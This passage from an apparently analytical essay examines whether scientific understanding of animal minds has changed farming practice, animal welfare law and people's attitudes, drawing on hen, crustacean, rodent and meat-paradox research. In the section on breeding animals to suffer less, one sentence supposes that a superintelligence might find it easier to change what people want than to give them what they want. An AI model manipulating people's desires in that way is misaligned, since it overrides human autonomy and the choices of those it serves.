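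The producers then turned to Congress. A 2025 bill, the Save Our Bacon Act, would have stopped states from imposing such rules on meat from elsewhere. In 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill with nearly identical wording, according to the campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*. The Senate's draft, which left this wording out, failed in committee by 10 votes to 11 in August (Smith 2026, *Prop 12 battle continues as farm bill stalls again*). In September the committee advanced a version that leaves state welfare laws alone (Animal Wellness Action 2026, *Senate Agriculture Committee Moves Ahead with Partisan Farm Bill*). Humane World for Animals has since declared in *Major victory* that the attempt to override those laws was defeated.

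According to Nicol, the share of American hens kept cage-free rose from 13 percent in 2017 to 24 percent in 2021. It has since passed 40 percent. Ohlemeier (2026) reports in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* that some food companies have switched completely to cage-free eggs, while others, including Land O'Lakes, have fallen short of promises they made about ten years ago.

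Hens want much the same things in Iowa as in Denmark, and the research was published in journals that anyone could order. Farms treated hens differently from place to place because of votes, campaigns and companies' fear of bad publicity. Most Californians who voted for Proposition 12 had probably never heard of a push-door experiment. In Britain, too, public concern came before the research. Harrison's book led to Brambell's committee, which led to the experiments. Nicol, who has spent a career measuring what hens want, recalls unusually strong empathy with animals as a child.

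Understanding what animals wanted did matter once people had decided to act. Without it, they might have given hens a thicker floor and no nest. It also removed the excuse the minister had used in 1966. European officials relied on scientific reviews when they wrote the rules.

### How far an indifferent farmer would go

Farmers often say that they look after their animals because healthy animals produce more. The agricultural economist John McInerney drew a curve of animals' welfare against their output to show how far this is true. The curve begins with animals living almost wild, which produce little. Shelter, regular food and medicine improve their lives and raise output. After welfare peaks, the farmer can still get more output by crowding the animals or making them grow faster, but their lives get worse. Eventually they become so stressed or sick that output falls too.

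An owner with λ = 0 improves the animals' lives only up to the point where profit is highest. If their welfare is below that point, the owner will improve it because doing so raises profit. The owner will then refuse any further improvement that costs more than it earns, even a cheap one.

Brambell rejected the idea that high output proves good welfare. He observed that people forced to be inactive put on weight and don't take this as a sign of contentment. Output per building is even weaker evidence of welfare. Suppose a cage holds four hens that lay 300 eggs each, or 1,200 in all. With six hens, each lays only 250, but the cage yields 1,500. If the extra eggs are worth more than the extra birds and their feed cost, the owner will crowd the cage, knowing from the egg records that every hen is doing worse.

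Up to a point, slaughterhouses profit from treating animals more kindly. Temple Grandin, an American animal scientist, studied what frightens cattle on the way to slaughter, such as shiny reflections, dangling chains and slippery floors. She also devised a simple scoring system that counts how many animals fall, how many bellow and how many the worker stuns with the first shot. When she surveyed American plants for the government in 1996, only three of ten beef plants stunned at least 95 percent of their cattle with one shot. In 1999, after McDonald's began using her system to audit its suppliers, about 90 percent of 41 plants met that standard.

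Most plants managed this by maintaining their stunning equipment, training workers and making small repairs. They could have done so in 1996, but now a very large customer was counting and could take its business elsewhere. McDonald's was also under pressure, having faced years of criticism from campaigners. In *The Importance of Measurement to Improve the Welfare of Livestock*, Grandin argues that better handling raises productivity too. For example, calm cattle have fewer bruises, and plants have to cut bruised meat away.

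Training for farm workers had a similar effect. In Australia, Paul Hemsworth, Grahame Coleman and colleagues taught workers on pig farms, and later dairy farms, how animals react to slaps, shouts and sudden movements. Many handlers had not realised that even mild slaps could make pigs afraid of people. In trials published in 1994 and 2002, trained workers handled their animals more gently than untrained workers did, and the animals were less afraid of them. The trained workers' sows also tended to have more piglets, and their cows to give more milk.

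These trials give some support to the view that understanding animals raises concern for them, since the workers' attitudes improved along with their behaviour, and nobody had picked them for liking animals. But gentle handling costs almost nothing and seems to be profitable, so workers who cared only about milk would have had reason to make the same change. The nest experiments were a harder test, since they showed that hens want nests, and providing nests lowers profits. Most egg producers kept their barren cages until the law or their customers stopped them.

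### Changing the animal instead

A farmer who learns that an animal doesn't suit its cage can change the cage or the animal. Brambell suggested changing the animal in 1967. Caged hens sometimes peck one another to death, and farmers prevented this by cutting off part of the beak, which he called a vile practice. He asked why breeders had put so little effort into producing hens that were docile as well as productive.

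The geneticist William Muir later showed that breeding could help hens do better in group cages. Breeders had usually picked the hens that laid the most eggs, some of which did well by bullying their neighbours. Muir instead picked whole cages of hens that did well together. In a paper published in 1996, he reported that yearly deaths in group cages fell from 68 percent to 9 percent within two generations, and that eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. This helped both the hens and their owner, who didn't have to give them more room.

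Breeding for growth has moved farms further from giving chickens what they want. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed, and at eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. The modern birds' parents have the same genes and would become obese if they ate freely. Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour*, report that farmers therefore feed them about a third of what they would choose to eat, which leaves them chronically hungry. Breeders understand this well, but people want cheap chicken. Nicol adds that companies that breed laying hens must be measuring traits such as bone health, because they select for them, yet they publish far more about egg production.

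Some proposals would go further. In the 1980s researchers found that a strain of hens born blind pecked one another less than sighted hens and laid at least as well. The philosopher Paul Thompson calls this the blind chicken problem. If blind hens suffer less in crowded barns, it is hard to say what is wrong with breeding them, though most people feel that something is. In 2009 Adam Shriver, a philosopher and critic of factory farming, suggested engineering livestock that mind pain less. He cited mice that lack certain genes and still react to an injury but seem less bothered by it afterwards. He thought this approach might help animals where moral argument had failed.

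Both ideas use a detailed understanding of animals to reduce suffering and improve W by changing what the animal wants or feels. Owners don't have to give anything up, so even an owner with little concern for the animals might agree. A superintelligence that knew how to change what people want might likewise find that easier than giving them what they want now. But farmers have shown little interest in livestock that feel less pain, perhaps because they lose no money from pain that doesn't reduce growth.

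## The record of animal welfare law

Animal welfare laws show what a society requires everyone to do for animals, including people who don't care about them. If learning about animals' minds leads people to accommodate the animals, new evidence that a species can suffer should tend to lead to new legal protection for it, even when few people like the species and many profit from it.

### Laws older than the science

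In 1822 the British Parliament passed a bill, introduced by the Irish landowner Richard Martin, that made it an offence to beat or mistreat horses, cattle and sheep. The British government's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (Defra, 2025) calls Martin's Act the world's first known animal welfare law, although colonists in Massachusetts had forbidden cruelty to domestic animals in 1641. Nobody had yet studied animal pain scientifically, but Martin and his allies thought it obvious that a flogged horse suffers.

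In 1876 Parliament began to require a licence for painful experiments on live vertebrates. Some of the people who best understood animals' bodies had not wanted this requirement. The physiologist Emanuel Klein told a royal commission that he had "no regard at all" for the suffering of the animals he used. Charles Darwin also knew a great deal about animals, but he told the same commission that needless cruelty in experiments deserved "detestation and abhorrence", and he had helped draft a milder bill.

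The European Union's treaties have described animals as sentient beings since 1999, after campaigners collected more than a million signatures. The current version, in force since 2009, requires governments to give full regard to animals' welfare while respecting religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, which allows bullfighting to continue. Scientists had published plenty of evidence about animal sentience by then, including Dawkins's work on hens, but most Europeans had never doubted that a pig can feel pain. An animal whose suffering people did doubt is a better test of whether scientific evidence changes the law.

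### Grading the evidence on crabs and octopuses

After Brexit the UK did not carry over the EU's recognition of animal sentience, according to UFAW's *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law* (2022), so ministers wrote their own law. Their bill at first covered only vertebrates, according to LSE's *Invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (2023). The government also commissioned a review of two groups of invertebrates: cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs, lobsters and prawns.

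Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and asked whether each kind of animal meets eight criteria:

1. It has nociceptors, nerve cells that detect damage.
2. It has brain regions that bring together information from different sources.
3. Its nociceptors connect to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics change how it responds to injury.
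5. It trades off a threat against a possible reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly when hurt or threatened.
7. It learns to associate one thing with another, beyond just getting used to a stimulus or more sensitive to it.
8. When injured, it behaves as if it values painkillers.

For the fifth criterion, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs abandoned kinds of shell they disliked more readily than kinds they preferred, so they seemed to be weighing the shock against the shell. For the eighth, Robyn Crook injected octopuses with dilute acid. The octopuses later avoided the chamber where they had been injected, and came to prefer one where they had been under local anaesthetic.

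No single criterion proves sentience. The reviewers rated their confidence that an animal met each one, from "no confidence" to "very high", and counted the criteria rated high or very high. They called the evidence "substantial" if there were three such criteria, "strong" if there were five and "very strong" if there were seven.

| Animals | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
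|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Below the scale |

A low score meant scientists had done little research, and the reviewers were never highly confident that a group failed a criterion. But they had picked animals that seemed likely to be sentient, and they thought jellyfish might well have failed.

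The prawns that people farm in the largest numbers are penaeid shrimps. Birch and colleagues were highly confident only that these shrimps have nociceptors, which an animal without feelings could also have. They still recommended protecting all decapods and cephalopods, pointing out that the law already protects every vertebrate based on research on a few species, such as laboratory rats. A sceptic could answer that prawns are only distantly related to crabs, so the recommendation for prawns rests more on caution than on evidence.

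The government accepted the advice and widened the bill, a change that required little sacrifice. This is the clearest case in this area of a law changing because of research on animals' minds, and the animals it added are ones that people mostly know as food.

### What the Sentience Act requires

The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines "animal" as any vertebrate except a human, any cephalopod and any decapod. The Act set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals. A minister must reply to Parliament within about three months, but may reply that nothing will change. The committee's recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, a condition that closely follows the EU treaty.

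The Act creates no offence and puts no duty on anyone who catches, sells or cooks a lobster. UK-Vet Livestock's *The role of the Animal Sentience Committee* explains that the committee can't report on local authorities' decisions or on matters that belong to the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Birch and colleagues had also advised adding both groups to the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it a crime to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering. Ministers could do this by regulation, without a new Act, but have not. In January 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* compared the definitions in the country's animal laws and found the differences "unjustifiable on scientific grounds". For example, a scientist needs a licence for a painful experiment on an octopus but not for one on a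 crab. In a June answer, published as Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2026), a minister said the Home Office prefers to begin with voluntary standards for crabs and other decapods because it can introduce them sooner.

*Breaking News* (Veit, 2026) reprints a letter of 26 November in which 126 academics and professionals asked ministers to make the other laws consistent. They also asked for a regular procedure for deciding when evidence about a new group, such as farmed insects, is strong enough to review its status. No such procedure exists. Crabs and octopuses were reviewed because a bill was already going through Parliament, not because the evidence had reached an agreed threshold.

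### Boiling lobsters

Lobsters had some protection under British law before 2022. Regulations dating from 2014 in Wales and 2015 in England forbid causing an animal "avoidable pain, distress or suffering" while killing it, and this rule covers invertebrates. The Welsh minister Irranca-Davies (2024) confirmed that it protects decapods such as lobsters. But the shellfish industry's trade association, SAGB (2026), complained that the government had never told businesses or customers what the rule meant in practice.

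The evidence on boiling mattered because of the word "avoidable". A lobster may take several minutes to die in boiling water. *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) summarises a letter in which the Animal Law Foundation, a legal charity, said that a competent cook can split a lobster in half in ten seconds or less. The foundation argued that boiling a lobster alive must already be illegal because a quicker method exists, and it was ready to go to court. *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (Restaurant Online, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the government promised guidance making clear that live boiling is not acceptable.

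The strategy contained no ban and no timetable, as The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* pointed out, although Semafor's *England will ban boiling lobsters alive* (2025) presented it as a ban. In late March 2026 the guidance was still being developed, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cephalopods and Shellfish* (2026). In November the Animal Welfare Committee (2026), which advises the government, still listed its own review of decapod welfare as a future project.

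The reviewers' other advice has had no more effect. They wanted to stop shops from selling live crabs and lobsters to untrained people, but a minister said the government had "no plans" to do so, according to Parallel Parliament's *Shellfish* (2025). They also wanted to restore a ban on declawing, in which fishermen twist off a crab's claws and throw the animal back. The UK banned this in 1986, before most of the modern research. An EU regulation overrode the ban in 2000, although nobody had found that declawing hurt crabs less than previously thought.

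Retailers have moved faster than the government. The campaign group Crustacean Compassion found that 19 of 30 companies it assessed had policies against selling live crustaceans for home cooking, according to Pressat's *UK retailers race ahead of live boiling ban to protect crustacean welfare* (2026). Part of the industry's care for these animals is financially motivated. SAGB's *Developing best practice guidance on crustacea handling and despatch* (2022) acknowledges that crabs and lobsters fetch the best price when they arrive alive and in good condition.

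Almost 80 percent of the British public thought it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if they feel pain, according to a YouGov poll that Restaurant Online cites. Most people therefore seem to have had some concern for these animals already, so evidence that boiling hurts them could change what people supported without increasing that concern (λ).

### Banning farms that don't exist

Birch and colleagues were "convinced that high-welfare octopus farming is impossible", because octopuses are solitary and often attack one another in confined spaces. Washington State and then California banned octopus farming in 2024. A bill in Colombia would ban intensive farms for octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, along with imports from such farms (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026, *Colombia Wants to Ban an Industry Before It Starts*). The bill cites a Mexican operation where 52 percent of the animals died,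 many through cannibalism.

The Spanish seafood company Nueva Pescanova spent years planning a commercial octopus farm in the Canary Islands. It abandoned the plan in July 2026, according to Compassion in World Farming's *Stop octopus farming and the expansion of carnivorous aquaculture*. The charity had campaigned against the farm for five years and counts the decision as a victory, but the farm may also have looked like a poor investment because octopuses eat each other.

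These bans reflect what scientists have learned about octopuses, but they did not require anyone to close a business or stop eating octopus. Neither Washington nor California had any octopus farms. Fishing boats around the world still land hundreds of thousands of tonnes of wild octopus a year, and Birch and colleagues could not recommend any method of killing octopuses at sea as humane.

### Rats and mice in American laboratories

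In the United States, the main federal law on laboratory animals excludes most of them. Congress passed it in 1966, after magazine stories about dealers who stole pet dogs and sold them for research. It first covered dogs, cats, monkeys, apes, rabbits, hamsters and guinea pigs. In 1970 Congress extended it to other warm-blooded animals that the Department of Agriculture chose to include, and the department left out rats, mice and birds.

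Campaigners sued, and in 2000 the US Department of Agriculture agreed to write rules for birds, rats and mice used in research. Research organisations objected to the expense and paperwork, and Congress blocked the rules. In 2002 Senator Jesse Helms added an amendment to a farm bill that changed the definition of "animal" in the Animal Welfare Act, suggesting that a mouse was better off in a clean laboratory than being digested inside a snake. The definition now excludes birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus* bred for research.

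Scientists know rats and mice better than almost any other animals, and test painkillers on them because they expect a rat's pain to work much like a person's. Injured rats will choose water containing a painkiller, so they meet the last and most demanding of the criteria applied to crabs and octopuses. Doubt about whether rats and mice suffer was not why Congress excluded them. An animal's usefulness to science depends partly on how closely it resembles us, and laboratories use so many rodents that protecting them would have cost more than protecting any other species.

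Nobody knows how many rats and mice laboratories use, because laboratories don't have to report them. In 2021 the veterinarian Larry Carbone obtained figures from 16 large institutions and found that rats and mice made up 99.3 percent of their mammals. Laboratories across the country had reported about 780,000 mammals of the species that the law covers. If those made up the other 0.7 percent nationwide, there were about 111 million rats and mice.

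Research groups objected that big universities breed unusually large numbers of mice, and some preferred totals of roughly 10 to 25 million. The estimate depends heavily on the percentage of laboratory mammals assumed to be rats and mice. If it were 95 percent instead of 99.3 percent, the same calculation would give about 15 million rats and mice. At either percentage, the law excludes the great majority of laboratory mammals.

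Other rules cover many of them. Institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, must follow a policy that applies to all live vertebrates. A committee has to review each experiment, and researchers are supposed to minimise pain. Many private companies voluntarily follow similar standards to gain accreditation. But a company with no federal funding and no accreditation can often experiment on mice without federal welfare inspections. Birds not bred for research, such as those in zoos, gained federal standards in 2023, after campaigners sued over the department's long delay.

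British law has covered experiments on rats and mice since 1876, but the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research. British and American scientists read the same journals, so a difference in knowledge about mice cannot explain the difference between the two laws.

### Chimpanzees and the question of need

Chimpanzees had much more public support than mice did. Britain stopped licensing experiments on great apes in 1997, and by 2011 the United States was almost the only country still using chimpanzees for invasive medical research. When NIH proposed moving a group of semi-retired chimpanzees in New Mexico back to a research centre, the public objected, and NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether it still needed chimpanzees for research.

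The institute's committee reported in December 2011 that most research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. It proposed that medical experiments continue only if the knowledge was important to public health, scientists could not get it from another animal or ethically from people, and the chimpanzees lived in surroundings suited to their species. The committee split evenly on whether scientists still needed chimpanzees to develop a hepatitis C vaccine.

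NIH accepted the recommendations. In 2013 it decided to retire all but 50 of its chimpanzees, and in 2015 it decided to retire those as well. By then, researchers had almost stopped asking to use the chimpanzees. The government had also listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, which made experiments on them harder to justify.

Understanding of chimpanzees played a part in this. The committee acknowledged that their closeness to humans raises special ethical problems, and some of the people who objected had read Jane Goodall's work. But invasive research continued for half a century after she described chimpanzees making tools in the early 1960s. It became less necessary shortly before 2011, when scientists gained better alternatives, such as cell cultures and mice with human liver cells. The committee asked whether people still needed the chimpanzees, and its rules would have let the experiments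 continue if the answer had been yes.

### Elephants in court

Lawyers for the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group, ask courts to apply habeas corpus to apes and elephants. Habeas corpus is a procedure that lets a prisoner challenge an unlawful detention. The group's best-known client was Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo in New York. In an experiment published in 2006, Happy repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in a mirror, which many researchers take as a sign of self-awareness.

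New York's highest court ruled against Happy in June 2022 by five votes to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote that nobody disputed that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care and compassion, but that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings and elephants cannot take on legal duties. She warned that a ruling for Happy would have "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", since people might then bring similar cases for pets, farm animals and laboratory animals. The dissenting judges, Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera, replied that courts had used habeas corpus before to free people whom the law did not treat as full persons, including slaves, and that Happy's captivity was unjust.

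In January 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar case for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The state's habeas corpus law applies to a "person", and the court held that an elephant is not one, however sophisticated its mind or social life. More research on elephants would not have changed the outcome under that reasoning.

Both courts were interpreting the law, and judges who cared deeply about elephants might have ruled the same way and left the matter to legislators. Still, DiFiore accepted what scientists had found out about elephants, and her warning about pets and farms was openly about how much else people would have to give up if the argument succeeded.

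Courts elsewhere have gone further. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who had been living alone in a zoo, and she moved to a sanctuary in Brazil. In 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court recognised that wild animals can hold rights, in the case of a woolly monkey called Estrellita. She had died in a zoo a few weeks after officials took her from the woman who had kept her for 18 years. Ecuador's constitution already gave rights to nature, so recognising animal rights was a smaller legal change for its judges than it would have been for New York's.

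### Wealth, education and stronger laws

In 2008, the economist Joshua Frank asked whether there is an "animal welfare Kuznets curve", in which harm to animals rises and later falls as a country develops. Simon Kuznets had proposed this pattern for inequality, and environmental economists had proposed a similar one for pollution. In Frank's version, people escaping poverty buy more meat, so farms harm more animals. As people become richer still, they start to pay for better treatment, and the total harm may fall.

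Total harm is the number of animals multiplied by the harm to each. If a country goes from eating 10 chickens per person a year to 30, harm to each bird must fall by two thirds to bring the total back to where it started. A law that makes a chicken's life a third less bad would be a real improvement for the chicken, but the country would still be doing twice as much harm as before. Frank thought there were some signs of a curve, although the data were thin. Michael Morris compared countries in 2013 and concluded that better animal welfare was related more to equality of income than to income itself.

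World Animal Protection, a charity, graded the animal welfare laws and policies of 50 countries in 2020 on a scale from A to G. None earned an A. The six that earned a B were all rich European countries: Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK. But the United States got a D and Japan an E, while India, which is much poorer, got a C. The six B grades are also not fully independent evidence, since most of those countries share EU law and Britain inherited much of it.

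The effect of education is even harder to isolate, because people in rich countries also spend longer at school. Manfredo and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared American states. More schooling may also teach people very little about animals, so even a clear link between schooling and stronger laws would not show that understanding animals led to those laws.

### Exemptions and enforcement

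Most American states exempt "customary" or "accepted" farming practices from their cruelty laws. Once enough farmers adopt a practice, it becomes customary and hard to prosecute, whatever scientists later discover about the animals. In 2008 New Jersey's Supreme Court struck down a state rule that counted a practice as humane if agricultural colleges routinely taught it, because the legislature had asked for humane standards and not just common ones. Federal law has required slaughterhouses to stun cattle and pigs since 1958, but the Department of Agriculture doesn't apply that law to poultry, including the more than nine billion chickens Americans slaughter each year.

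British law has no blanket exemption of this kind, but words like "unnecessary" and "avoidable" can have a similar effect. With these words, the law forbids suffering mainly where people can easily achieve the same purpose another way. This wording therefore helps a lobster, which a cook can kill quickly, much more than a chicken whose low price depends on how it is kept.

Even a clear ban may change little. The EU has forbidden farmers to cut off pigs' tails routinely since the 1990s, yet most pigs in most member states still have their tails cut off. In the United States, beagles have the full protection of the Animal Welfare Act and the affection of most Americans. Yet when federal inspectors recorded dozens of violations at a Virginia facility where the company Envigo bred beagles for laboratories, the Department of Agriculture imposed no fine. About 4,000 dogs went to new homes only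 after the Justice Department sued in 2022.

Defra accepts that enforcement in England has systemic problems, including poor coordination between agencies and too few offences being detected. Farmed fish are less protected than most livestock. Slaughterers must spare them avoidable pain, but no detailed rule requires stunning, and three government bodies told the charity Animal Equality that they carry out no routine inspections of fish slaughter. *Thirty Years to Decide How Fish Should Die* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026) reports that official advisers first recommended legislation in 1996 and returned to the subject in 2014 and 2024. The government promised new requirements in December 2025 but had not published a draft by October 2026.

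## Comparisons and experiments that separate knowledge from self-interest

People's knowledge of an animal and their reasons for using it often change together, which makes it hard to tell which of them affects how they treat it. Cases where only one changes help separate the two. Psychologists have designed experiments to create such cases, and one psychologist noticed an existing case in a building where he worked.

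### Mice in one building

Harold Herzog described a biology building at the University of Tennessee in a 1988 essay, "The Moral Status of Mice". Most of the mice there were research subjects. A committee had to approve any experiment on them, and trained staff fed them and cleaned their cages. Other mice ran loose in the corridors, and staff regarded them as pests and caught them on glue traps, where a mouse could struggle for hours. Herzog doubted that the committee would have approved an experiment that involved sticking mice to cardboard overnight.

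The building also held mice that were food for snakes. A researcher could put a live mouse in a snake's cage as food without asking permission, but would have needed approval to do the same thing to study how the mouse defended itself. At home, Herzog's family gave his son's pet mouse, Willie, a funeral while setting snap traps for the mice in their kitchen.

People placed the mice in different categories, but the mice belonged to the same species, and most of the pests were escaped research mice or their descendants. Glue hurts a mouse just as much after it has escaped, and many people in the building knew that. Their understanding of mice therefore can't explain the different rules.

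This was an observation of one building, not an experiment, and mice in different roles caused people different problems. A loose mouse can contaminate research or spread disease, so even someone who cared equally about every mouse might have wanted the pests gone. But the risk doesn't explain why nobody had to consider how much pain the traps caused.

Laboratory animals can also move into a better role. In *Ethical Aspects of Relationships Between Humans and Research Animals*, Herzog (2002) cites the sociologist Arnold Arluke, who studied several dozen research facilities and found that staff often singled out an animal as a pet and kept it out of experiments. One vet told Herzog that she had fallen "instantly in love" with a beagle puppy due to die in an experiment. She asked a technician to swap it for another dog, and later felt guilty that the second dog had died. At a veterinary school,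 a supervisor, Helen, had to choose which dogs would die in practice surgery. She chose the nuisances first and left the dogs that staff had grown fond of until last.

These stories give some support to the view that understanding raises concern, since the people who spent the most time with the animals were the most likely to become attached to them. But the concern was for particular animals. The vet knew that both dogs could suffer, and the swap saved one without reducing the number that died. Sometimes concern didn't save any animals. Herzog's fellow student Ron Neibor spent nearly a year studying a group of cats, which he named and played with almost every day. At the end he had to kill them to examine their brains. He refused other students' offers to do it for him, and became depressed and withdrawn over the several weeks it took.

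### The meat paradox

Most people who eat meat say they dislike seeing animals harmed. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. People can resolve it by giving up meat, but most don't, and researchers have looked for other ways they cope with it.

Someone who enjoys bacon may respond to evidence that pigs are intelligent in three ways. They may ignore it, accepting that pigs are intelligent but giving that fact no weight when they consider whether eating pigs is wrong. In the earlier model, this means giving less weight (λ) to the animals they eat. They may deny it by deciding that pigs aren't so intelligent, which lowers their estimate of the harm (W). Or they may avoid it, for example by not reading an article about it, so that they never have to revise that estimate. The person keeps eating bacon in all three cases, but the three responses call for different experiments.

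### Ignoring a fact

Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, began with an animal that nobody could have an interest in eating. They asked 59 Americans to imagine that scientists exploring another planet had discovered a species called trablans. Some participants read that trablans use tools, solve problems and learn rules, while others read that they can do none of these things. One of the scientists then suggests hunting trablans for meat, although the expedition already has enough food.

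Among people who had read that trablans were intelligent, 93.5 percent (29 of 31) voted against hunting them, compared with 60.7 percent (17 of 28) of the others. Participants also rated the animals' moral standing (how wrong it would be to harm them) on a seven-point scale, where the intelligent trablans scored 5.17 and the unintelligent ones 3.73. Keen meat-eaters answered much like everyone else. In a follow-up, intelligence mattered about as much when the scientists were running out of food.

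So information about an animal's mind can change how people think it should be treated, even when they have never heard of the animal. But people give up nothing by sparing an imaginary animal, and most wanted to spare the trablans even when they thought the animals were stupid.

Piazza and Loughnan then tested whether this still happens with an animal that people do eat. They gave British people who ate pork a description of pigs, of tapirs, which some people eat in Asia and South America, or of trablans, which settlers on the distant planet were now farming. The descriptions differed only in the animal's name and in whether it was cleverer or less clever than a dog. Participants then read that people farm the animal in cruel conditions. They said how bad and how guilty they felt about this and about eating the animal, and how wrong it was to eat it. The average of their answers was the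 animal's moral standing score, from 0 to 100. The final sample was 143 people.

In another experiment, 117 British people read about pigs only. Some gave their own views, while others predicted the views of John, an imaginary man who owns a dog, loves bacon and has just come across the same information.

| Whose view, and of which animal | Score if described as unintelligent | Score if described as intelligent | Difference |
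|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, of trablans | 54 | 77 | 23 |
| Participants, of tapirs | 62 | 78 | 16 |
| Participants, of pigs | 44 | 53 | 9 |
| Participants, of pigs (experiment with John) | 33 | 43 | 9 |
| John, of pigs (as participants predicted) | 29 | 60 | 30 |

Participants who read that pigs were intelligent believed it and rated them as clever as tapirs or trablans, but gave them about 25 points less moral standing. The researchers conclude that people disregard an animal's intelligence when they eat that animal themselves.

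The evidence that people treat pigs differently is weaker than it first appears. Intelligence had a statistically significant effect for tapirs and trablans but not for pigs. That shows a difference only if the effect for pigs is reliably smaller than the effect for the other animals, and the test comparing them was not significant (p = 0.32). Each group had only about 24 people. People who read that pigs were stupid also didn't quite believe it, so the two descriptions changed opinions of intelligence less for pigs than for the other animals.

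In both experiments, the description of intelligent pigs raised their moral standing by about 9 points. Neither result is significant alone, but an average that gives more weight to the more precise result has a 95 percent range of roughly 0 to 18 points. The information probably affected people who eat pigs, but only a little.

The comparison with John is stronger. People expected the information to affect him about three times as much as it affected them, a significant difference (p = 0.018). The researchers found it again in two other combined samples totalling 168 people. Participants evidently thought that pigs' intelligence was a good reason for someone to feel worse about eating them. They might have overestimated the effect on John, though, because a story in which a dog owner learns that pigs are cleverer than dogs suggests how he ought to react.

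### Denying it

A person who ignores a fact about an animal doesn't change their beliefs about it. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) tested whether wanting to eat an animal does change those beliefs. They showed 66 meat-eating Australian students a picture of a cow or a sheep and said that it would be moved to another paddock to eat grass. Later the students saw the other animal and read that it would go to an abattoir and then to supermarkets. They rated each animal on 15 mental capacities, such as pain, fear and planning. The average rating was 4.30 out of 7 for the animal staying on the farm and 4.08 for the one that would become meat.

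Whether an animal will be slaughtered next week has no bearing on whether it can feel fear today. But the students always rated the animal bound for slaughter second, so they might have rated it lower for some other reason, such as boredom.

The researchers' last experiment dealt with this problem and separates knowledge from self-interest better than any other in this field. Another 120 students rated the mind of a cow or a sheep, then wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. They all had to think about the same facts, but half expected to taste roast meat afterwards and half expected to taste apples. The food was on the table while they wrote. The experimenter then left to fetch plates and asked the students to rate the other animal while they waited. The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among students expecting meat and hardly changed among those expecting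 apples, from 4.40 to 4.38.

The students who lowered their ratings more also reported a slightly better mood (a correlation of 0.19). This fits the researchers' explanation that denying an animal's mind makes eating it more comfortable. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in mood. The drop in ratings was also small, at a quarter of a point, and the students still thought that cows had minds.

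Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the comparison between paddock and abattoir with 959 American meat-eaters. They published their plan and a journal platform reviewed it before they collected any data, so they couldn't pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The rating fell from 4.81 to 4.66, a drop about three quarters the size of the original effect after allowing for how much answers varied. They kept the original order, with the animal bound for slaughter second, and did not repeat the experiment with roast meat. FORRT's *Don't Mind Meat?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat these studies.

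Jacobs and colleagues also confirmed an earlier finding by Bastian's group that people attribute less mind to animals they are willing to eat. Across 32 species, the correlation between perceived mind and edibility was −0.45. This correlation can't show whether the eating or the belief came first, since people may have started eating cows partly because cows seemed unintelligent. The result also depends on which animals are included. A 2019 study by Catarina Possidónio and colleagues, which included more mammals and birds, found no such link. And people who thought animals in general had richer minds were hardly less willing to eat them (a correlation of −0.06).

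### Avoiding it

People who avoid learning a fact don't have to ignore or deny it. In *Unpalatable truths* (2022), Leach, Piazza and colleagues asked 311 British meat-eaters how much they wanted to avoid information about the sentience of farm animals, and measured their commitment to meat with statements like "I don't want to eat meals without meat". People who were more committed to meat were more inclined to avoid the information (a correlation of 0.26).

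The researchers also tested whether people who love meat are simply less interested in animals. They offered 429 people in Britain and the United States articles about pigs or dogs, some describing the animals as intelligent and others as unintelligent. People more committed to meat were less interested in reading about intelligent pigs, but about as interested as other people in intelligent dogs and unintelligent pigs. They seemed to be avoiding only the information that made eating pork harder to defend.

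The researchers then measured behaviour by asking 707 people to look through a website, which was a scientific article for some and an online butcher's shop for others. Pop-up windows, which nobody had to read, gave facts about the minds of either farm animals (pigs, cows and chickens) or pets (dogs, cats and horses). People who were more committed to meat closed the windows about farm animals sooner than other people did, but not the windows about pets. Each window also linked to more information. Commitment to meat made no clear difference to whether people clicked, but only 42 people clicked on any link, too few to reveal much.

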